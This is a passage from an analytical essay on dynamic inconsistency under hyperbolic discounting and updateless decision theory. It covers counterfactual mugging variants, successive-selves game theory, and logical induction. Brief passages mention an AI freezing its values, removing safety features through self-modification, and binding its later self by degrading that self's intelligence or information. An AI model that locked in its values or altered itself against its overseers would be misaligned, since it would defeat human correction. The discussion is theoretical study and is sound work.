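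Using the weights of day 0 for life is fixed-date discounting with the weights 1/(1 + date), so the agent's plans are stable. An agent that follows rule (b) might still feel drawn to the 100 on day 30, but it never acts on the feeling, and its choices are the same as a fixed-date discounter's. Changing the decision rule in this way therefore brings back the arbitrary day zero.

The standpoint must also stay fixed. Suppose it moved forward with the agent, so that the agent always used the weights it had L days ago. The agent would then weight a reward by 1/(1 + L + delay), which still depends on the delay. Multiplying every weight by 1 + L gives the hyperbolic form with k = 1/(1 + L), which is flatter but still not exponential. With L = 5, the agent keeps its plan to wait for the 150 until day 26, then switches to the 100, five days later than with L = 0. With L = 10, it waits for the 150.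 But if the later reward were 140, it would plan on day 0 to wait and then take the 100 on day 30.

### A mugging with a delayed prize

A modified version of counterfactual mugging combines both causes of broken plans. The terms are the same as before, except that Omega pays the $100 d days after the date it would have asked for the $10. The agent counts each dollar as one unit of utility, weighted by 1/(1 + delay in days). The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $10 today.

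An updateful agent refuses whatever d is, since it knows that the prize belongs to a branch that did not occur. Now let the agent use the beliefs it held before the toss, together with the discount weights it had T days before today. T = 0 gives rule (a), because the agent then uses its present weights, and a larger T gives rule (b). Refusing is worth 0. Paying is worth

½ × (−10)/(1 + T) + ½ × 100/(1 + T + d)

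This is at least 0 if 100 × (1 + T) is at least 10 × (1 + T + d), so the agent pays if

d ≤ 9 × (1 + T)

If the agent is indifferent between paying and not paying, the formula counts it as paying. The agent pays if the prize comes within 9 days under today's weights, or within 279 days under the weights of 30 days ago.

| Delay of the prize | Value of paying, today's weights | Value of paying, weights of 30 days ago |
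|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 3.33 | 1.23 |
| 100 days | −4.50 | 0.22 |
| 300 days | −4.83 | −0.01 |

At a delay of 5 days, the agent pays if it goes back to its prior. At 100 days, it pays only if it also goes back to its earlier weights. An agent that follows rule (a) therefore refuses at 100 days, although a month ago it would have given up as much as 0.22 units of immediate utility for a lock that made it pay. It is dynamically inconsistent even though it never revised the beliefs it uses to choose. At 300 days, the agent refuses under either rule, but this doesn't break an earlier plan, because a month ago it would not have wanted to commit to paying.

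With exponential weights, the value of paying becomes ½ × γᵀ × (−10 + 100 × γᵈ). The factor γᵀ cannot change its sign, so the decision no longer depends on T. With γ = 0.95, the agent pays for any delay up to 44 days, whether it uses today's weights or those of a month ago. It must still use its beliefs from before the toss, because an updateful exponential agent refuses Omega at every delay. Neither exponential discounting nor choosing from the prior can therefore replace the other.

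Under rule (a), an updateless agent also needs discount weights for the past if the prize comes before the request. Suppose Omega would ask for the $10 on day 30 after heads, but would pay the $100 on day 25 after tails. On day 30, after heads, the agent has to weigh $10 today against $100 that it would have received five days ago had the coin landed tails. Discount functions normally assign weights only to the present and the future. That is enough for an updateful agent, which cannot affect what has already happened, but an updateless agent's response can make a difference to an earlier date in another branch.

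If the agent gives past rewards no weight, paying is worth ½ × (−10) = −5, and it refuses. On day 0 it would have wanted to commit to paying, because both dates were still ahead of it. This reversal happens even if the agent discounts future rewards exponentially. Strotz's theorem does not rule it out, because the theorem covers only choices among future rewards. To keep its plan under rule (a), the exponential agent must extend its formula backwards and give a reward five days ago the weight 0.95⁻⁵, or about 1.29. It would then value past rewards more than present ones, which is odd for an agent that discounts because it is impatient. Rule (b) avoids this problem, because from day 0 both dates lie in the future.

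### Values that refer to "now"

UDT's formulas do not show the choice between rules (a) and (b) because their utility function cannot depend on what day it is. Demski and colleagues treat u as a random variable, a quantity that has one value for each way the world might turn out. Suppose one possible history contains 100 on day 30 and nothing on day 35, and another contains nothing on day 30 and 150 on day 35. A function that takes only a history as its input gives each of them a single number, so it ranks them the same way every day. The hyperbolic agent's valuations also depend on the current day. The history with the 100 is worth 3.23 if today is day 0 and 100 if today is day 30, but a complete history includes both days without marking either as the present.

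A history includes the delays between its events, so a utility function can discount a reward by how long it comes after the agent's birth, or after the day Omega asks for money. It cannot discount a reward by how long it comes after today unless "today" is replaced with a specific date or event, and then the reward's weight no longer changes as time passes.

Philosophers call words such as "now", "here" and "I" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them and when. Values can also be indexical, such as wanting a pain to be over soon or wanting it to happen to anyone but oneself. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai writes that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, which means that an agent with such values would choose to change them or its way of deciding if it could. He says UDT "solves" this problem (the scare quotes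 are his) by assuming that the agent has no indexical values. The assumption is implicit in the type signature of the utility function, which specifies the function's inputs and outputs. People do seem to have indexical values, and Dai lists what to do about them as the first of several open problems. He is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track.

His earlier essay, *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), works through the version of the problem that concerns "I". Dai considers three ways to build a selfish agent:

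- The agent's utility depends on its own perceptions. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that tries to maximise the reward it will perceive.
- The agent's utility depends on the state of the world and never changes, and its designers include a detailed description of the agent in the utility function when they create it.
- The agent's utility depends on the state of the world but changes as it learns. It starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

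Only the agent with the built-in description is reflectively consistent. The other two refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Dai doubts that people are like the consistent agent, since nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain.

The agent with the changing utility function refuses to pay, even though Dai specifies that it is otherwise a variant of UDT. It still gives heads and tails a probability of ½ each. But once it has seen heads, it no longer cares about its counterpart that saw tails, so it assigns the prize no utility, and the expected utility of paying is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 0 = −5. An updateful agent sets the probability of the tails branch to zero, while this agent sets the utility there to zero, so in both cases the branch adds nothing to the expected utility. Using the prior under rule (a) therefore keeps the agent to its original plan only if what it learns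 does not also change what it cares about.

A case from the discussion below Dai's essay involves no predictor or coin. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist hopes that whichever copy chooses will give the other copy two units. But the copy that chooses is also an egoist, so it takes the one unit for itself. Like the hyperbolic agent on day 30, it has learned nothing about the world that the original did not expect, only which of the two copies it is.

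In the same discussion, a commenter suggests that selfishness may not require a detailed self-description, because an agent can simply point to itself, much as an address in a computer's memory leads to the right data as long as it stays on the same computer. "I" keeps referring to the same person over an ordinary life, but this fails if someone copies her. "Now" is much less stable, because an agent that stores the instruction "care most about the present day" applies it to a different date each morning. Delay-based weights can therefore lead an agent to break its plans in an ordinary week, whereas selfish values could do so only in unusual cases.

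### Freezing values or rewinding them

An agent that can alter itself has two ways to stop its values from shifting. Dai points out that an AI with a changing utility function would make its current values permanent, since this best serves those values. A human might instead think the earlier changes were a mistake and restore her earlier values. If she restores the values she had before her first observation, she is no longer selfish.

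The hyperbolic agent has the same two options. On day 30 it can freeze its present weights, take the 100, and keep every plan it makes from then on. Or it can rewind to the weights of day 0 and wait. If it rewinds far enough, its impatience almost disappears, much as selfishness does in Dai's case. Both options make its plans stable by applying one day's preferences to every other day, so stability gives it no reason to prefer one option. Dai does not choose between them. He even leaves open that people might keep their present, supposedly irrational way of deciding, because they might value having a decision theory that is not too alien to them.

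Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, arrived at rule (b) by objecting to rule (a). He considered a version of UDT in which the agent returns to an earlier state of belief, briefly searches for a good policy from there, and then applies that policy to what it now knows, using its present utility function throughout. Ngo found this suspicious because an agent that goes back so far that it doesn't know who or where it is might not know what it cares about either.

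Ngo first considered letting the earlier agent choose a policy that would suit the various utility functions it might later have, but this would require adding up the utilities of different agents, and there is no standard way to do that. He then proposed that the agent should return to both its earlier beliefs and its earlier preferences, including any about how its values should develop. It would then choose both a policy and a procedure for forming values from experience. Ngo admits that it seems strange for an earlier self to tell a later one to change its utility function, but he doubts that this is any stranger than telling it to change its policy, since the later self got its values from somewhere.

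Rule (b) is less rigid if the agent has preferences about how its values should develop. A woman of 20 who cares little about old age may still want her priorities to reflect what she comes to understand by 60, in which case she would endorse her later preferences in advance. The hyperbolic agent in the example has no such wish. Judged by its day-0 weights, switching to the day-30 weights loses it 0.94 units with no benefit in return. If it also valued the freedom to follow its impulses at more than 0.94 units, it would take the 100 even when judging by its day-0 preferences.

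Ngo's proposal goes against a common view of whose preferences count. Schwarz (2024), in *Aggregating utility across time*, also holds that utility belongs to whole sequences of events. AI researchers often add up the utilities of the separate stages of a task instead. By that method, a life of eleven barely tolerable stages, worth 1 each, scores higher than a short, happy life of one stage worth 10. Most theorists regard the zero point of a utility scale as arbitrary, so subtracting 2 from every stage should make no difference, but it reverses the result to −11 against 8. For Schwarz, the utility of a sequence measures how much the agent prefers it to other sequences. But preferences can change, and he says the agent's first choice must depend on the preferences it has at that time. He also thinks an agent should treat its future self as it would treat a different agent. On this view, the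 agent's preferences on day 30 should decide what happens on day 30.

Someone who pays Omega under rule (a) acts on probabilities she knows are out of date, but she does so for something she still values, money in either branch. Someone who waits on day 30 under rule (b) acts on weights she no longer has, and gets nothing she now wants more than the 100. An argument for paying Omega therefore doesn't by itself justify rule (b), which also needs a reason why a person should serve an earlier self whose priorities she has given up. If the earlier self can psychologically bind the later one to an action, no such reason is needed, and DiGiovanni points out in *Against dynamic consistency* that updateless decision theory isn't needed either.

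### The self-trust theorem

An agent with one prior and one utility function has no reason to adopt such bindings, and Demski and colleagues prove this for UDT 1.1, the version of the theory that chooses a whole policy at once. They ask which properties an agent would keep if it could rewrite itself, because an AI system's safety features are of little use if the system has a motive to remove them. They say that an agent at one moment trusts the agent at another moment if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify that other agent.

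The proof by Demski and colleagues relies on translating self-modification into ordinary behaviour. A self-modifying action forces the agent to give particular responses to particular observations. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. If a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron, the counterpart would be a convincing pretence of doing so. To find the effective policy of a policy π, written eff(π), one replaces each self-modifying action with its counterpart and writes the responses it would have forced directly into the policy, repeating this until no self-modifying action remains. The agent then does outwardly what it would have done under π, without modifying itself. Demski and colleagues assume that this procedure always ends and gives only one result, which excludes, for example, modifications that undo each other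 in an endless loop.

The theorem also needs an assumption that they call Policy Fairness. If two policies have the same effective policy, they must have the same expected utility:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then Eₚ[ u | π = π₁ ] = Eₚ[ u | π = π₂ ]

A world that penalises agents for walking east is fair in this sense, because an agent can walk another way, whereas one that penalises agents for running on the wrong kind of processor is unfair. Some fairness assumption is unavoidable, because an environment could otherwise reward agents merely for having modified themselves.

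**Theorem.** Under Policy Fairness, an agent that follows UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.

**Proof.** Let πₘ be any policy that includes self-modification. Its effective policy eff(πₘ) includes none, so eff(eff(πₘ)) = eff(πₘ). Since πₘ and eff(πₘ) have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility by Policy Fairness. Some policy without self-modification is therefore just as good as πₘ, so no self-modifying policy can be better than all the others.

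In the 100-or-150 example, suppose that on day 0 the agent can install a free lock that will make it wait on day 30. One self-modifying policy is "install the lock, then reach for the 100 on day 30", where the lock overrides the second part. Its effective policy is "pretend to install the lock, then wait on day 30". If u uses the weights of day 0, both policies are worth 4.17. An agent that will follow the second policy gains nothing from the lock, so it would not pay even a small price for it.

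The proof compares the two policies by a single function u, which a discounting agent can do on day 0 by using u₀ for both. The difficulty is in the step from policies to behaviour, because the agent can do without the device only if, on day 30, it will carry out the policy it selected on day 0. Under UDT 1.1 it will, because it either looks up the stored policy or repeats the calculation with the same p and u. If it instead repeats the calculation with uₙ, as rule (a) requires, it finds that taking the 100 is best. It then won't follow the policy "pretend, then wait", even though that policy is still worth 4.17 by the weights of day 0. On day 0 the agent therefore has to compare 4.17 with the device and 3.23 without it, so it strictly prefers the device.

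Policy Fairness can hold throughout this example, since the device brings no reward except through the behaviour it causes. The theorem does not carry over to rule (a) because no single maximisation settles what the agent does on both days. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with their result for a related reason. They write that when one calculation fixes the whole policy, there are not really two separate points of decision, one of which could trust the other. An agent that follows rule (a) with hyperbolic weights does have two, and at the earlier one it has good reason to distrust its later decision. Under rule (b) the theorem applies again, with u₀ in place of u, but it shows only that the agent has no motive to modify itself as judged by u₀. Judged by its day-30 weights, an agent about to wait would gain 75 units by abandoning u₀.

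Demski and colleagues also prove a version for UDT 1.0, in which the agent chooses each response separately and does not have to know what its other responses will be. This is closer to the situation of an agent that must trust a later self whose actions it cannot predict. This version explicitly assumes a single utility function. The agent must be certain that each of its actions, whatever it turns out to be, maximises Eₚ[ u | π(o) = a ], with the same u that it uses now. A hyperbolic agent that knows how its weights will shift cannot be certain of this on day 0, because it knows that it will be maximising something else on day 30.

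## Treating successive selves as separate agents

Rule (b) keeps the hyperbolic agent to its plan by applying the day-0 weights to every later day. The agent could instead use each day's weights for that day's choice and treat its life as a series of decisions by different agents. Philosophers call the agent at one moment a time-slice, and economists often speak of successive selves. On this approach, the day-0 self deals with the day-30 self much as it would deal with a stranger whose preferences it knows.

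### Naive, sophisticated and committed agents

A naive agent does not know that its weights will shift. Every day it makes the plan that is best by that day's weights and expects to carry it out. A sophisticated agent knows how its weights will shift, so it predicts its later choices and plans around them. A committed agent binds its later selves to the plan it now considers best. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who knows that he becomes short-sighted in the evenings and pours his alcohol away in the morning. He is sophisticated, and pouring the alcohol away makes him committed for the evening.

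In the choice between 100 on day 30 and 150 on day 35, the naive agent plans on day 0 to wait, sees no reason to give up anything for a lock, and takes the 100 when day 30 comes. The sophisticated agent foresees that its day-30 self would take the 100. If it can't prevent this, it ends up with the 100 too. If it can get a lock on day 0, it will give up as much as 0.94 units of immediate utility for it. With the lock, it becomes a committed agent and gets the 150.

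Foresight is useful even when an agent can't bind its later choices, if it can adjust an earlier choice to the later one it predicts. In the gym example, a sophisticated agent knows that it won't exercise, so it doesn't buy the membership. It gets 0, while the naive agent gets −1.

An agent can put off buying a lock. Suppose buying the lock reduces the agent's utility that day by 0.5 units. The agent always gives a loss tomorrow half the weight of the same loss today. An agent that foresees its choice on day 30 but trusts itself to buy the lock tomorrow will therefore postpone the purchase every day until day 21, when it no longer wants the lock. A fully sophisticated agent works backwards. On day 19 the lock is worth only 0.49 to it, so it would not buy one then or later. On day 18 the lock is worth 0.64, and the agent knows it won't buy one later, so it buys. All the earlier selves foresee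 this and leave the purchase to the day-18 self.

### An equilibrium between selves

Lattimore and Hutter turn this backward reasoning into a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses only the action at its own step but values all rewards from then on, weighted by its own discount function. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, whatever has happened so far, no player could increase its total weighted reward by changing its action while the others follow the policy. If the game has a last step, one can find an equilibrium by working out the last player's best action, then the previous player's, and so on back to the start.

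In their example, the first self weights rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. The second self weights rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. The first self can take a reward of 4, which ends the game, or take 1 and pass the move to the second self. The second self can then take 3 at step 2, or take 1 and leave a reward of 3 for step 3.

| Agent | Rewards | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
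|---|---|---|---|
| naive | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| sophisticated | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| committed | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The naive agent passes the move because it expects to collect 1, 1 and 3, but its second self takes the 3 at once. The sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 4. That is the equilibrium, although the first and second selves would both prefer the rewards 1, 1 and 3. A third self that values its own reward at all would prefer them too, since it would get 3 instead of nothing. The selves cannot reach this outcome because once the first self passes the move, the second gains by taking the 3.

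Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists even if the game never ends, provided that the value the agent can still obtain shrinks to zero over time. They first set all rewards after some distant step to zero, which makes the game finite, and find an equilibrium by working backwards. As they move the cut-off later, some sequence of the resulting policies converges to a limit. This limit is an equilibrium of the original game because the rewards beyond the cut-off matter less and less.

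There may be more than one equilibrium. In the stopping game, where the reward grows the longer the agent waits, a naive agent looking only one step ahead never stops. A sophisticated agent with the same horizon stops whenever it expects its next self to continue. This gives two equilibria, one in which the agent would stop at every odd step and gets a reward of 1/2, and one in which it would stop at every even step and gets 2/3. The first self can choose the better one by continuing, but in general it is unclear how selves would settle on the same equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to give an agent consistent weights in the first place.

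An equilibrium policy can also make choices that no fixed set of weights would produce. Suppose chance decides whether the agent plays the three-step game above or a version in which the reward that tempts the second self is cut from 3 to 1. Both versions offer 4 now or the rewards 1, 1 and 3. The agent takes the 4 in the original game, but in the second version the temptation is gone, so the first self passes the move and the agent collects 1, 1 and 3. Rule (b) could never produce this pattern, because an agent that applied one day's weights throughout would rank the two streams of rewards the same way in both versions.

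### Combining what the selves want

The selves might do better under a compromise. The 100-or-150 example has 31 selves, one for each day from 0 to 30. Of these, 21 prefer to wait, the day-21 self is indifferent, and nine prefer the 100. A majority vote would favour waiting.

A vote ignores how strongly each self cares. One could instead add up their discounted utilities, which reverses the result. Over the 31 selves, the 100 is worth 403 in total and the 150 only 284. The day-30 self alone favours the 100 by 75 units, while the 21 patient selves together favour waiting by less than 19.

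The day-30 self has such large numbers only because each self counts a unit of utility on its own day as 1. That is a convention, and rescaling a self's weights would not change its preferences, so nothing the selves choose can reveal whether a unit for the day-30 self matters more, less or as much as a unit for the day-0 self. Other conventions give other totals:

| What every self counts as 1 | Total for the 100 | Total for the 150 | Favoured |
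|---|---|---|---|
| a unit of utility on the self's own day | 403 | 284 | take the 100 |
| a unit of utility on day 30 | 3,100 | 3,232 | wait |
| a unit of utility on day 35 | 5,114 | 4,650 | take the 100 |
| the gap between its better and its worse option | 9 | 21 | wait |

In the last row, each self's worse option counts as 0, so every self with a preference has equal weight and the sum gives the same result as the vote. This method treats mild and strong preferences alike, though it may look fair. For the day-20 self, waiting is only about 3 per cent better than taking the 100, while for the day-30 self the 100 is worth four times as much as the 150.

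The zero point of the utility scale decided the example in *Aggregating utility across time*, but it makes no difference here. The same selves exist whichever reward the agent takes, so adding a constant to one self's utilities changes both totals equally. The comparison depends instead on the size of each self's unit. Economists face the same difficulty when they try to add up different people's utilities.

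The totals also depend on which selves are counted. The selves of days 31 to 35 do not take part in the choice, but the 150 is still ahead of them if the agent waits. Under the first convention, waiting is worth another 342.5 units to these five selves, and the 100 is worth nothing to them if past rewards have no weight. Including them raises the total for waiting to 626, well above 403. An agent with consistent weights does not need to decide which selves to count or how to scale their utilities, because its selves all rank the options in the same way and any positive scale gives the same answer.

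Bargaining avoids the problem of scale. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) proposes a bargaining rule for an AI that is unsure what people value, with the AI's hypotheses about their values as the parties. The rule takes the policy an updateful agent would follow as the default and calculates how much each alternative would increase utility under each hypothesis. It then selects the policy with the largest product of these gains, which is the Nash bargaining solution. Doubling one party's utilities doubles the product for every policy, so it does not change which policy is selected.

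The same rule can apply to selves, considering only policies that leave no self worse off than the default. In the three-step game, the default is the equilibrium, which is worth 8 to the first self and 0 to the second. The rule selects the rewards 1, 1 and 3, which the selves could not reach separately. These give them gains of 1 and 6, with a product of 6, and no other policy benefits both. Where the selves' interests conflict, as in the 100-or-150 example, the default determines the outcome. The default there is to take the 100, and the agent does so because waiting would make nine selves worse off. If the default were to wait, the agent would wait, because taking the 100 would make 21 selves worse off.

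### The view that nothing needs repair

If successive selves are like separate people, their disagreement may not be a fault. The economist Robin Hanson took this view in an exchange on LessWrong, where he remarked that economists accept that preferences can rationally change with context, including time. Two people can want different things at the same moment without either being irrational. Hanson saw no reason to judge one person at two moments more harshly, though he called such conflicts unfortunate.

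In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), the philosopher Brian Hedden develops a general theory along these lines. His first principle is that the attitudes a person ought to have at a given time do not directly depend on her attitudes at other times. His second is that her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes should play the same role in her reasoning as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. Hedden supports both with puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and builds exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Working out what each duplicate ought to believe requires knowing what evidence it has, but not whether it is the same person as the woman in New York.

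That paper deals only with beliefs. *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2013) applies a similar approach to action. Hedden discusses a case adapted from Parfit in which a left-wing Russian nobleman of 20 will inherit $100,000 at 60, by which time he expects to be right-wing. He can sign a contract now that will give half the money to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give the other half to right-wing causes. Each self wants to make its own donation whatever the other does. But the two donations cancel out, so both selves would rather keep all the money. The nobleman is in a prisoner's dilemma with himself. Hedden holds that rational requirements apply to the decisions a person can make at a given moment, not to sequences of acts over a lifetime. Neither donation need be irrational, so making both does not show that the nobleman was irrational, even though it wastes the money.

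The hyperbolic agent can make the same defence. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines a fundamental requirement across time as one that a person can break without breaking any requirement that applies at a single time. Each day the agent ranks all its options and chooses the highest, so it could be irrational only by breaking a requirement across time, and Hedden denies that any such requirement is fundamental. The philosopher Fullhart offers a further defence, arguing that a theory can be consistent, guide action and serve as a standard for criticism even if it leads people to outcomes that are bad by its own aims.

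Hedden's view still limits how successive selves can rationally differ. He imagines a physicist, Fickle Frank, who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without new evidence. Hedden thinks Frank is irrational, because the same evidence ought to lead to the same beliefs, whether in one person at different times or in different people. If a similar rule held for preferences, the day-0 and day-30 selves could rank the rewards differently only if some difference between them justified it, and only the date has changed. The defence therefore also needs the premise that being close to a reward is a good enough reason to care more about it.

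Other philosophers argue that some requirements do extend over time. Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, suggests that they govern processes, such as a piece of reasoning, and that Hedden's arguments do not count against such requirements. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends a requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Neither proposal clearly implies that the hyperbolic agent is irrational. On day 30 the agent's plan has no details left to fill in, and the agent reconsiders it by an orderly comparison of 100 with 25. Showing that the agent is irrational would take a requirement not to reopen a settled plan merely because one's preferences have shifted, which is much closer to the point in dispute.

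DiGiovanni uses time-slice rationality to argue against updateless choice. He considers a game with two transparent boxes, one of which holds a small sum. A predictor has put $1 million in the other only if it predicted that the agent would leave the small sum. Before the game, the agent wants to be the kind of agent that leaves the small sum. Once it can see the $1 million, leaving the small sum gains it nothing. An updateless agent would reply that the policy of leaving it earns the most money. DiGiovanni answers that this is true only according to the prior, which is uncertain about what the box contains, while the later self can see the contents. Insisting on the prior would therefore assume what the updateless agent has to prove.

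DiGiovanni also thinks people overestimate how far an intention binds a later self. He compares forming an intention to declaring support for a social norm, which doesn't oblige anyone else to follow it. The two selves he describes share their values and differ only in their evidence. The hyperbolic agent's selves also differ in their values, so the day-30 self has even less reason to honour the plan.

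### Binding and cooperating

One reply to the no-repair view is that the agent itself will try to change its situation. The day-0 self would pay for a lock, and the day-30 self would pay up to 75 units to break it. A lock that costs 0.5 to install and 10 to break is useless, because the day-30 self would break it. If the day-0 self failed to foresee this, the agent would pay for both the lock and its removal and still end up with the 100, much as the nobleman pays for two donations that cancel out. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* describes a drastic way for an AI to bind its later self. The AI might reduce that self's intelligence, resources or information, so that it follows the old plan for fear of making a worse decision on its own.

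Paying for a lock does not alone show that an agent is irrational, since people also pay for locks against each other. Hedden's approach even implies that the agent should buy the lock. If the young nobleman knows that he can determine what his older self will do, it is irrational for him not to do so. An agent that can easily alter itself will therefore tend to develop stable plans, whether or not it was making a mistake before. One comment in the exchange with Hanson includes the stronger claim that people who could easily bind their future selves would be irrational to let those selves have different preferences. Another raises the question of whether people should treat their future selves as slaves.

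The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom DiGiovanni quotes, presses the point about binding with Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue someone stranded in the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach the city. In the desert, she would gladly rig a bomb to blow off her arm if she didn't pay. Carlsmith asks why she should not skip the bomb and simply pay. DiGiovanni replies with a case in which the hitchhiker's mother, who values her daughter's survival just as much, meets them in the city, and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that the mother burn $5. The mother has no reason to do so, since her daughter is already safe, and DiGiovanni thinks the daughter's later self is in the same position. The analogy works only if the driver's prediction did not depend on how that later self would choose. It did depend on this in the original case, whereas the mother's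 choice played no part in the rescue.

The same consideration applies to the three-step game, where the first self acts on a prediction of what the second will do. Suppose the second self keeps its own weights but chooses from the prior, as in rule (a), and gives past rewards no weight. If its policy is to take the 3 at once, the first self will foresee this and take the 4, leaving the second self with nothing. If its policy is to take 1 and then 3, the first self will pass the move and the second self will get 6 by its own weights, so it chooses this patient policy. Both selves do better than in the equilibrium, and neither has to adopt the other's utility function. An updateful second self would take the 3 for a value of 9 once the first self had passed, so a sophisticated first self would not pass.

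According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, part of the theory's idea is to drop the requirement that an equilibrium be subgame-perfect. A person may then carry out a costly threat if being known for doing so usually deters others. Dropping that requirement isn't enough in the three-step game, because the second self actually faces the temptation and would gain by giving in. It holds back only because it evaluates its policy from before the first self's move.

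This kind of cooperation requires an earlier choice that the later self's policy can influence. In the 100-or-150 example without a lock, the earlier selves have nothing to decide, so under rule (a) the day-30 self still takes the 100. One participant in the exchange with Hanson argues that some set of compromise preferences should always leave present and future selves all better off. That is true of the three-step game but not of a single choice between 100 and 150, where every gain for the day-0 self is a loss for the day-30 self. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats cooperating with one's past self as a consideration separate from decision theory. An agent that cared about such cooperation for its own sake could still have a reason to wait, but it would then value something besides its discounted rewards.

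Selves can also gain by cooperating over many similar choices. *On Defecting On Yourself* recounts the psychologist George Ainslie's theory that addiction is a prisoner's dilemma between a person's selves over time. A drinker who gives in just after New Year, when he had every encouragement to stop, can hardly expect to resist on an ordinary Tuesday. His choice today affects what he can expect of himself later, so never drinking again and always giving in are both stable patterns.

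Suppose a hyperbolic agent with weights 1/(1 + delay in days) can have 100 today or 180 tomorrow. It values the 180 at 90, so it loses 10 units by waiting. If it will face the same choice three more times, at ten-day intervals, it now prefers to wait on each of those occasions. By today's weights, waiting is worth 5.9 units more than taking the 100 on the first of them, 3.4 more on the second and 2.4 more on the third. If waiting today ensures that it waits on all three, the total gain of 11.7 outweighs the 10 it loses now. But the self that faces the last choice has no later choices to influence and will take its 100. If the selves can all foresee this, the self before it has no reason to wait either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier self.

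Even an endless series of choices may not help if the temptation is large. By the day-30 self's weights, waiting for the 150 loses 75 units. If the same choice came up every 30 days and waiting now ensured that the agent waited on the next hundred occasions, those later waits would gain only about 7.4 units, so the day-30 self would still take the 100.

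## Learning logical facts

Rule (b) uses the agent's beliefs and utility function from an earlier moment, when the agent had seen less of the world and had less time to think. The difference in thinking time has not mattered so far, because the agents in the examples could work out whatever followed from what they knew. Real agents, however, learn some things only by calculating. A logical fact is a truth that calculation alone can establish, such as whether a distant digit of pi is odd. An agent that has not yet done the calculation has logical uncertainty about that fact.

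An agent that consults its earlier beliefs has to decide what to do with what it has worked out since. If it sets all of this aside, it can't compare its options, because even knowing that 150/36 is greater than 100/31 takes calculation. If it keeps all of it, it will sometimes break its plans.

### A mugging with a digit of pi

Suppose Omega plays counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi instead of a coin. An odd digit counts as heads and an even one as tails, and the stakes are the same. The digit is so far along that the agent can't compute it when it first hears the rules. Later the agent computes that the digit is odd, and Omega asks for the $10.

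An agent that uses the computed digit gives "odd" a probability of 1 and refuses to pay. An agent that ignores the digit still gives "odd" a probability of ½, values paying at $45, and pays. Before the calculation, the first agent would also have wanted to commit to paying, so it is dynamically inconsistent, even though it has observed nothing new in the outside world.

Between these two cases are agents that have done part of the work. If p is the agent's probability that the digit is odd, paying is worth

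100 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 100 − 110 × p

which is positive if p is below 10/11, or about 91 per cent. An agent that consults its beliefs from a moment when p was 90 per cent pays, and one that consults them from a moment when p was 92 per cent refuses.

An odd digit of pi could not have been even, whereas a coin that landed heads could have landed tails, so Omega would have to imagine an agent that correctly computes something false. Ngo compares the pi version with a mugging that depends on whether there are infinitely many primes. An agent could be wrong about one digit of pi without being wrong about much else, but to believe that there are finitely many primes, it would have to give up much of the rest of mathematics. Omega would then need a definition of the imagined case that the agent accepts as fair, and paying is less attractive if the agent doubts that Omega has one. Some people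 think an agent should stick to its prior about physical facts but update on mathematical ones. But before calculating the digit, the agent faces the same stakes and probabilities as in the original game, so it has the same reason to want to commit to paying.

### Beliefs that start out arbitrary

The pi version assumes that the earlier agent had a sensible belief to go back to, an even chance that the digit was odd. Logical induction, the best available theory of logical uncertainty, does not guarantee such a belief. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed it in 2016. It treats an agent's beliefs as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If shares in "the digit is odd" cost 50 cents on day n, the agent's probability that day is 50 per cent. Computer programs called traders buy and sell at these prices while a separate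 process proves more and more sentences. The prices count as a logical inductor if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Demski and colleagues describe this standard as a relaxed version of the Dutch book argument, which assumes that whoever offers the bets knows no more than the agent. It is hard to say which logical facts an agent knows, since some consequences of its beliefs are easy to work out and others would take years. Logical induction therefore requires only that the agent not be easy to exploit.

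The guarantees apply in the long run. An inductor's beliefs agree with one another in the limit, and it learns to trust its later beliefs more than its current ones. But the standard allows a limited profit in the first few days, so the first prices can be almost anything. An early inductor might price "the digit is odd" at 95 cents for no good reason, and an agent that consulted it would refuse Omega. It might also misjudge what Omega's rules imply. Demski and colleagues call the "prior" of such an agent terrible. What the agent would have committed to at the start is then more or less arbitrary.

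### A mugging with evidence

A poor prior need not do much damage if the agent can make use of better information later. To show when an updateless agent does so, Demski and colleagues change the coin in counterfactual mugging. Its bias is unknown, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Before the toss that counts, Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration tosses. If the final toss lands heads, Omega asks for $10, and if it lands tails, Omega may pay $100, according to one of two rules:

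- Version A: Omega pays if the agent would have handed over the $10 after the demonstration tosses that it actually saw.
- Version B: Omega pays with a probability equal to the total probability that the agent would hand over the $10, added up over all the demonstration tosses it might have seen.

In Version A, the agent should estimate the bias from the demonstration tosses and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. In Version B, the evidence is irrelevant and the agent should always pay, as it does with a fair coin.

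Suppose Omega shows ten tosses, all of which land heads. With a uniform prior over the bias, the chance of ten heads was 1/11, and the next toss now has an 11/12 chance of landing heads, slightly above 10/11. The table shows how a policy of paying in this situation scores when evaluated from before the first demonstration toss.

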